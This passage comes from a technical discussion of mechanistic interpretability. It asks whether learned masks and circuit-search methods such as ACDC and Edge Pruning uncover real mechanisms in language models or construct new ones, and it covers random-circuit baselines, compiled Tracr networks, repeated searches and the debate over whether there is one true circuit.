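- A real circuit can fail if the model has a backup. Removing M lets K take over, and the behaviour survives.
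- The test is no longer independent if the search trained for it. The searches of Yu and of Chen both reward a collapse when the circuit is gone, so a collapse on the training prompts was the goal of the search and not a test of its result.

If the search did not reward a collapse, I would still count one among the strongest evidence available, because the usual loss (task error plus size) does not favour circuits that the rest of the model needs.

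### Random circuits of the same size

A drop in performance needs something to compare it with, since removing any 30 units might do as much damage. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into statistical tests. They applied them to six circuits from earlier research, none of which came from a learned mask. Two were in small transformers whose circuits are known by construction. Researchers had found the other four by hand:

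- induction, the "Vernon Dursley" task from the reset-network experiments
- the indirect object task
- greater-than, which completes "The war lasted from 1973 to 19" with a later year
- docstring, which predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function

To make each random circuit, they combined random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had the required number of edges. They then compared the real circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. They tested whether the real circuit beats more than 90% of all such random circuits, which at the usual 5% level requires beating at least 96 of the 100.

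The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a random circuit can do worse by missing just one edge the task needs. If a task needs 30 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with probability 0.9, it includes all 30 only about 4% of the time. The docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

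Beating random circuits at reproducing the model's output is almost no evidence that a learned mask has discovered an existing mechanism. The search has already compared many masks by that measure or a similar one, so the mask it finds will beat random circuits whether it discovered the mechanism or constructed it. A fairer baseline is a mask trained the same way on a reset network or a control task.

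Removal is a different matter, because an ordinary search doesn't select for it. Shi and colleagues compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing random circuits of the same size. They also ran three stricter tests, and the table lists the results for the four circuits that researchers found by hand:

| Test | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
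|---|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit and the model each do better on about half the prompts | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Without the circuit, scores no longer depend on the intact model's scores | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The circuit has no unnecessary edges | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Removal hurts more than removing random edges from outside the circuit | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
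| Removal hurts more than removing a random circuit drawn from the whole model | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The two circuits known by construction passed all of the first three tests, so passing is possible. However, a circuit passes the first two when they find no difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the tests.

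Shi and colleagues found that, for the indirect object and greater-than tasks, replacing every edge in the model with its value from a matched prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A likely reason is that a model with every value replaced gives its ordinary answer to the other prompt, while a model with only some values replaced has to combine signals from two prompts. Part of the damage from removing a circuit may therefore come from this unusual mixture and not from the loss of the circuit. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

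Random circuits used to test a learned mask should match it in the kind of unit and the layer as well as the number of units, because removing 30 early units can do far more damage than removing 30 late ones. The researcher should also repeat the removal with more than one replacement value, and trust the result only if the circuit stands out from the random ones with every value.

### Networks whose circuits are already known

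The checks so far all rely on indirect evidence of an unknown mechanism. Another option is to test the search on a network whose mechanism is known in advance. The tool Tracr makes this possible by converting a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the true circuit follows from the program.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on two such networks, a two-layer one that computes the proportion of x's so far in a list and a three-layer one that reverses a list. The learned masks matched the true circuits edge for edge.

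This shows that a mask search can discover a mechanism, which the previous sections did not establish. It is weaker evidence about what the same search does in a trained language model. A compiled network contains little besides its program, so it has few spare features from which a mask could construct an alternative, and no backups or cancelling units. The search also needed different settings for the two programs. Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to apply too much or too little pressure towards small circuits in the list-reversing network, and solved this by training for 6,000 steps instead of the 720 they used on the other network. In a trained model, researchers would have no known true circuit to check their settings against.

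Replacement values matter here too. Conmy and colleagues found that their search method ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, recovered both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it set removed edges to zero. It did poorly on both when it used values from corrupted inputs instead. Bhaskar and colleagues also used zeros on these networks, but took replacement values from matched prompts everywhere else. Zero is probably a natural "off" value in a network compiled from a program, where an idle part contributes nothing. Since zero is often a poor choice in trained models, a perfect score on a compiled network doesn't show that the same settings will work on a trained one.

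Researchers have also scored search methods against circuits found by hand in trained models. The true positive rate is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method finds, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. Varying the size penalty changes both rates, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, their version of Cao's mask training. ACDC did better on the indirect object task, greater-than and the compiled list-reversing network. On greater-than, it selected 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the known circuit.

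Edge Pruning and ACDC score similarly when the comparison counts components instead of edges. On the indirect object task, the area under the curve was 0.83 for Edge Pruning and 0.81 for ACDC. On greater-than, it was 0.92 for Edge Pruning and 0.96 for ACDC. A component counted as found if the method kept any edge attached to it, which is lenient. The indirect object comparison also left out the MLP blocks, because the researchers who found that circuit had studied only attention heads.

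These scores are only as good as the reference circuits, and Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-found circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Shi and colleagues' results support the first concern, since they could delete about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the indirect object circuit's without making either circuit less faithful. A search that correctly left those edges out would score lower. Bhaskar and colleagues, whose method does well on this measure, prefer to judge circuits by their faithfulness to the model.

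On the indirect object and docstring tasks, both ACDC and subnetwork probing tend to miss components that work against the right answer, and this error is more informative than the overall scores. ACDC recovered these components on the indirect object task only when it used KL divergence as its measure and a very small threshold. They are part of how the intact model arrives at its answer, much like unit B in the toy model, and a mask that drops B lets A do a job it doesn't do in the intact model. The units that a search is most likely to leave out therefore include those whose absence lets a mask construct a new mechanism, so it is worth checking whether any removed unit lowers the right answer's score in the intact model.

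### Predicting something new about the intact model

A circuit that explains a model should allow predictions about inputs that had no part in finding it. The best example is the bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues, which correctly predicted, as described earlier, that the model would fail on long lists. The model must choose between one closing bracket and two, and the circuit works in three steps:

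1. A unit responds to each open bracket in the text.
2. An attention head averages that unit over all the words so far, because its queries are almost zero and it therefore attends to every word equally. The average represents how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second attention head acts as a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets, and otherwise one.

Averaging is an odd way to count, and it should fail in two ways. Suppose the open-bracket unit is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15.

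| Text | Open brackets | Words | Average | Brackets written | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | No |
| Flat list after a stray open bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | No |

Gao and colleagues found both errors in the unpruned model. As a nested list grew longer, the model's probability for the right answer fell, and its signal for nesting depth shrank. When they put an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

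This is a demanding test for a learned mask, because the search does not reward a circuit for predicting the intact model's mistakes. A model that counted brackets properly would not be expected to fail on long lists or because of a comment, so the result would have been unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

The prediction confirms the averaging but not every detail of the circuit, which was extracted partly by hand. In the intact model, a head in layer 3 computes nearly the same average as the head in layer 2 and amplifies it. Gao and colleagues removed the layer 3 head from the circuit and scaled up the layer 2 signal to compensate. They found that the two signals are close to interchangeable in the full model. Replacing the layer 3 signal with a rescaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for zeroing it. They also warn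 that rescaling can hide real differences between units if researchers apply it freely. The circuit therefore uses one head where the intact model uses two, and both errors would appear whether the model used one head or two.

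## Repeating the search and trying new inputs

Gao and colleagues tested one circuit on long lists and stray brackets, and its predictions held. But a mask search starts from random values and takes its examples in random order, so a second run may return a different circuit that makes different predictions. Repeating the search shows how much the result depends on chance, and new inputs help show which resulting circuit behaves like the intact model.

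### A hundred runs of one search

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated one search 100 times on the larger sparse model, using the two-name pronoun task. In this task, the right answer matches the first name, and every training prompt pairs a male name with a female one. The runs differed only in the starting mask and the order of the examples. The circuit reached the required loss in 77 runs.

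Drori then tried those 77 circuits on prompts in which both names had the same gender. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when only "him" and "her" were counted. Many of the circuits averaged about zero, far worse than guessing, so they were following a definite rule that was wrong for these prompts.

The two rules that fit the training prompts come apart only when the genders match:

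| First name | Second name | In training? | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Male | Yes | her | her |
| Male | Female | Yes | him | him |
| Female | Female | No | her | him |
| Male | Male | No | him | her |

Drori calls these the good circuit and the bad circuit. The loss doesn't separate them, so which one a run finds depends on its random starting point. Filtering out high-loss runs doesn't help, because the bad circuits pass the filter.

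Drori concludes that the intact model must use the first-name rule, since the other rule would score near zero on same-gender prompts. The figures also leave room for a mixture. The model averaged 0.89 on prompts with opposite genders and 0.81 on the others. Suppose the first-name rule adds G to the log odds of the right pronoun, and the second-name rule adds B when the genders differ and subtracts B when they match. Then

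$$G+B=\ln\frac{0.89}{0.11}\approx 2.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad G-B=\ln\frac{0.81}{0.19}\approx 1.45$$

which gives G ≈ 1.77 and B ≈ 0.32. This is only a rough estimate from averages, and the drop could have other causes. But if it is roughly right, the bad circuits took a weak signal that the model does use and made it the whole answer.

Repeating the search makes a researcher more likely to see the less common alternatives. If 30% of runs end at the second-name rule, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it, while ten runs have only about a 3% chance of all missing it. If n runs all return the same rule, the share of runs that would return a different one is probably below 3/n.

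Agreement between runs is still not evidence that the masks discovered an existing mechanism. In the toy pronoun model with the stronger cancelling pair, choosing unit A gives a lower loss than choosing unit C, so all 100 runs could return the constructed circuit.

### Choosing inputs that separate rival rules

New prompts of the same kind would not have exposed the second-name rule, so the researcher has to choose test inputs on which the plausible rules give different answers. To find such inputs, the researcher can list the prompt features that could predict the answer, then look for combinations that never occur in training.

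The pronoun task has two such features, the genders of the two names, which combine in four ways. Training fixes the answer for two of the combinations. The other two can each be "him" or "her", so four rules fit the training prompts. Two of these rules give the same answer whenever the genders match, one always "her" and the other always "him". The "always her" rule would pass a test with only female pairs, as would the correct rule, so the test needs male pairs as well. Results for male and female pairs should be reported separately, because a rule that is right on one and wrong on the other averages 0.5, which looks like guessing.

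Researchers can also vary the position of the first name, which always comes right after "when" in the training prompts. In one circuit Drori examined in the smaller model, an attention head distinguishes the first name from the second because its attention falls off along the prompt. If that is how the circuit works, a prompt such as "when the rain stopped and leo went to the shop, mia urged him" should weaken its signal. Researchers can then check whether the intact model's answer weakens too.

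For all these inputs, the researcher should compare the circuit's output with the intact model's output, not with the right answer. On same-gender prompts, a circuit that assigns the right pronoun 99% probability does not perfectly match a model that assigns it 81%. The researcher also has to check that the intact model has a definite behaviour on the new inputs, since otherwise there is nothing for the circuit to reproduce.

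Adding same-gender prompts to the training set would rule out the second-name rule, but prompts used for training, or for choosing among runs, can no longer serve as a test. Choosing the best of 100 runs can put at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the prompts used to choose into the mask. Even that little is enough to select a mask that exploits a particular weakness in a small test set, so the final check needs inputs that were not used to choose the run.

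### How much two masks overlap

Behaviour on new inputs shows whether two circuits follow the same rule. Whether they do so with the same parts is a separate question, which researchers usually answer with the Jaccard similarity, also known as intersection over union:

$$J(P,Q)=\frac{\text{units in both } P \text{ and } Q}{\text{units in } P \text{ or } Q}$$

The similarity is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common, but it means little without the overlap expected by chance. Chen and colleagues' two indirect-object masks share 96 edges, a similarity of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice chance, although Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. It is this large even though the second search penalized every edge it reused.

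A better comparison uses masks for different tasks. Lepori and colleagues trained three masks per model for each half of a rule, such as "inside" and "touching". If the mask locations reflect the target, the six pairs of masks that share a target should overlap more than the nine pairs that don't. That would show that the search is repeatable and depends on the task, but not that it discovers existing mechanisms, because a search that constructs circuits from the most convenient features would also use the same features each time.

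Circuits that overlap heavily can also behave differently. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues for judging search methods by whether the circuits they find preserve the model's behaviour, rather than by overlap with a known circuit. If a signal has to pass through 30 edges in a row, a circuit with only 29 of them is 97% similar to the full path but can't transmit the signal.

Training choices also affect the overlap. On the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning with different random seeds, and ACDC with the heads in each layer reordered.

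| Search | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, rewarded for right answers | 35 | 644 | 5% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the full output distribution | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| ACDC, removed edges set to zero | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| ACDC, removed edges take values from another prompt | 174 | 608 | 29% |

Chen and colleagues say that matching the full distribution makes the search look more stable than it is, because it keeps edges unrelated to the task. The table also fits another explanation, that a search with more ways to succeed spreads over more solutions. Runs agree less when the loss rewards only right answers or when the replacement value is zero, and these are the two choices that make it easier for a search to construct a circuit.

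### Twenty circuits and a core of three edges

To find circuits that differ, Chen and colleagues add a term to the loss after the first search. If R is the set of edges in the earlier circuit, E is the set of all edges and $l_e$ is the trainable number for edge e, the extra term is

$$\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Training penalizes an edge more if the first circuit used it, so the second circuit reuses that edge only if the benefit outweighs the extra penalty. Chen and colleagues applied this method to nine standard tasks, mostly tests of grammar. Both circuits scored above 91% on every task, and their similarity ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%.

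Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times per task. On the indirect object task, the circuits averaged about 930 edges with the overlap penalty, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, 20 edges did. They take this as evidence against a common core, but the size of the intersection is a poor guide to whether one exists. Suppose a model has a real core of 50 edges and each run finds each of them with 90% probability. Only about 12% of the core, or 6 edges, would then appear in all 20 runs. If the 20 circuits were random sets of edges of this size, no edge would appear in all of them.

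The 11 shared edges reached over 90% accuracy on the task when everything else was set to zero. Chen and colleagues then searched among them and found three that reach 86.7%. These three form a single path from the input through the first MLP block to head 7 of layer 10, and then to the output.

This circuit looks constructed. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand, the same head attends to the right name and lowers its score. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries and keys, so it should attend to every word equally and lower a name's score each time that name appears. The right name would then come out ahead, because it appears once and the wrong name appears twice. This explanation is inferred from the three edges, but it matches the accuracy and would mean that the mask gave the head the opposite role.

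Cutting the edges in the intact model also suggests that GPT-2 doesn't depend on this path. Cutting any one of the three edges blocks the path completely, yet accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Cutting any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, even though the second cut can't block the path any further. The edges must matter in some other way that the three-edge circuit doesn't show.

Chen and colleagues argue from a further experiment that even this core is dispensable. With all three edges forbidden, the search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but it could find good circuits once they split the prompts by the order of the names. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If every prompt has the form "Mary and John ... Mary gave the apple to", the answer is always the second name, and a circuit can succeed by position without working out which name appears once.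 The new circuits may therefore follow a different rule, like Drori's second-name circuits, and should be tested on prompts with the other name order.

Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They prove that many different sets of edges must add up to nearly the same output, using the same subset-sum reasoning as the theorems about random networks. This shows that many masks can work, whatever the intact model does.

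### Three readings of disagreement, and how to tell them apart

Runs can disagree for at least three reasons. The search may have constructed some of the circuits. The model may contain several routes that each produce the answer in normal operation, as Chen and colleagues believe. Or the circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism that share its essential units and differ only in incidental ones.

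Each circuit scores well by itself under every reading, so the scores can't distinguish the readings. We can distinguish them by taking the intact model and removing the units that the circuits don't share, first those found only in one circuit, then those found only in the other, then both sets. The table shows what happens for a female name when removed units are set to zero. In the second row, units D and E each write +2. In the third, M normally does the computation, and K takes over if M fails. In the last, F and G add 0.1 for every name.

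| Reading | Circuits from two runs | Intact score | Without the first's own units | Without the second's own units | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is constructed | A; C | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two active routes | D; E | +4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| A route and its backup | M; K | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| One mechanism, two descriptions | C and F; C and G | +2.2 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +2.0 |

If removing both sets of unshared units changes nothing, the mechanism lies in the units the circuits share. If they share none, neither circuit contains it. A backup can look like a second active route, but it is inactive in a normal run, whereas removing an active route lowers the score.

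The results of Chen and colleagues are a poor fit with the idea that two routes are active. Accuracy collapsed when the first mask's edges were cut, and this was typical of the 20 circuits for the indirect object task. Cutting one circuit's edges left an average accuracy of about 46%, although 19 other routes should have remained. Since the search rewards that collapse, a fairer test would cut only the edges that the circuits don't share.

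### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the last reading. The researchers used ACDC, not learned masks, to find circuits for copying. The model sees a random sequence of words such as A B C D, then some distracting words, then A B C, and must continue with D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training text, plus a control that mixed the bands, and ran the search on three fresh samples for each of these five conditions. They did this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which produced 75 circuits.

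Circuits from different bands differed barely more than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. A researcher with only one circuit per band would probably have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit from one sample on another sample from the same band, its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of the original. The edges outside the common core helped 81% to 97% as much on other bands as on the band they came from.

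The result also shows why the definition of a core matters. Edges found under all five conditions recovered 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 160-million-weight model, but only 14% in the largest. Edges found under at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Counting only the edges found under all five would have suggested that the largest model had almost no core, although a majority vote found one.

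Two further checks make the conclusion more credible. The core contained most of the heads known to be used in copying, including those that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what followed it. Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determines whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. They confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. Their method then found circuits that differed in both structure and behaviour, so it can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

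The equivalence of the 75 circuits is limited evidence that the masks found an existing mechanism. Most of the tests compare the circuits with one another while other edges carry values from an altered prompt, and two constructed circuits could agree in the same way. In the four larger models, swapping activations between bands at the last word made the output follow the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time. But a late layer may already hold the answer at that point, in which case the swap shows only that the bands represent answers similarly.

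They also found that overlap and accuracy depend on what counts as part of a circuit. If the test keeps every connection leaving a selected component, instead of only the selected edges, accuracy rises by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits that fail when tested as sets of edges can then look almost perfect, so repeated runs need to be compared at the same level of detail as the search.

### Every circuit in a very small network

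Repeated searches only sample the possible circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to test every circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

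They then looked for ways to read each perfect circuit as a chain of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in reverse, choosing two methods of computing XOR, swapping activations between inputs, and looking for neurons that behaved like the steps of each method. Both methods fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

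As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and every network had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

The 85 circuits are weaker evidence of 85 mechanisms than they seem, because the test runs each circuit alone. In the three-unit pronoun model, five of the eight masks get every name right, including the one that keeps only A, though only C determines the answer. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that changed activations inside the working network. But the networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues say it remains open whether the problem is as severe in large language models.

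### Whether there is one true circuit

Much interpretability research assumes that a network computes its answer in one particular way, which the researcher must find. This is a form of scientific realism. It is appealing for circuits because a network's computation is fully determined, and because predicting a model's behavior on untried inputs requires knowing what the model really does. On this view, finding 85 perfect circuits means that the test was too weak.

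*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a more pragmatic view, in which an explanation is a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers chosen questions about the network. The researcher chooses the questions, the allowed explanations and how to score errors. Those choices objectively determine which explanation is best, though several may tie.

The toy model shows how the questions break a tie. For a female name, "A decides the answer" and "C decides the answer" give these predictions about the intact model:

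| Question | Model's answer | If A decides | If C decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which pronoun does the model choose? | she | she | she |
| What if A takes its value from a male name? | she | he | she |
| What if C takes its value from a male name? | he | she | he |

The two explanations tie on the first question. Across all three questions, the second explanation is right every time and the first is wrong twice. Simplicity would not have separated them, since each involves one unit. Dropping questions can never break a tie, so a researcher who tests only outputs is left with more rival explanations.

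Realists can object that a surrogate may be useful and still wrong about the mechanism. The paper replies that realists face the same problem as everyone else, because they can claim to have found the true algorithm only if the evidence singles it out. Realists can also object that researchers can choose questions that favour their own explanation. The paper's answer is that researchers must publish the questions they choose.

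Méloux and colleagues point out a similar situation in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict exactly the same experimental results. Rival circuits rarely make all the same predictions. Drori's two rules differ on every same-gender prompt, and A and C differ as soon as someone patches either of them. As long as two circuits make different predictions about the intact model, realists and pragmatists have the same reason to run the experiment. They disagree only about circuits that give the same results on every test, where choosing one over the other doesn't change any prediction.

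When several explanations are still tied, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one. For learned masks, the researcher would report how many runs they made, how many passed the loss filter, and how many of those behaved in each way on new inputs. Drori's 77 circuits would no longer count as equally good, because those near zero on same-gender prompts don't match the intact model's 0.81. The remaining circuits may still differ in their edges, and the next step would be to compare them with the removal test.
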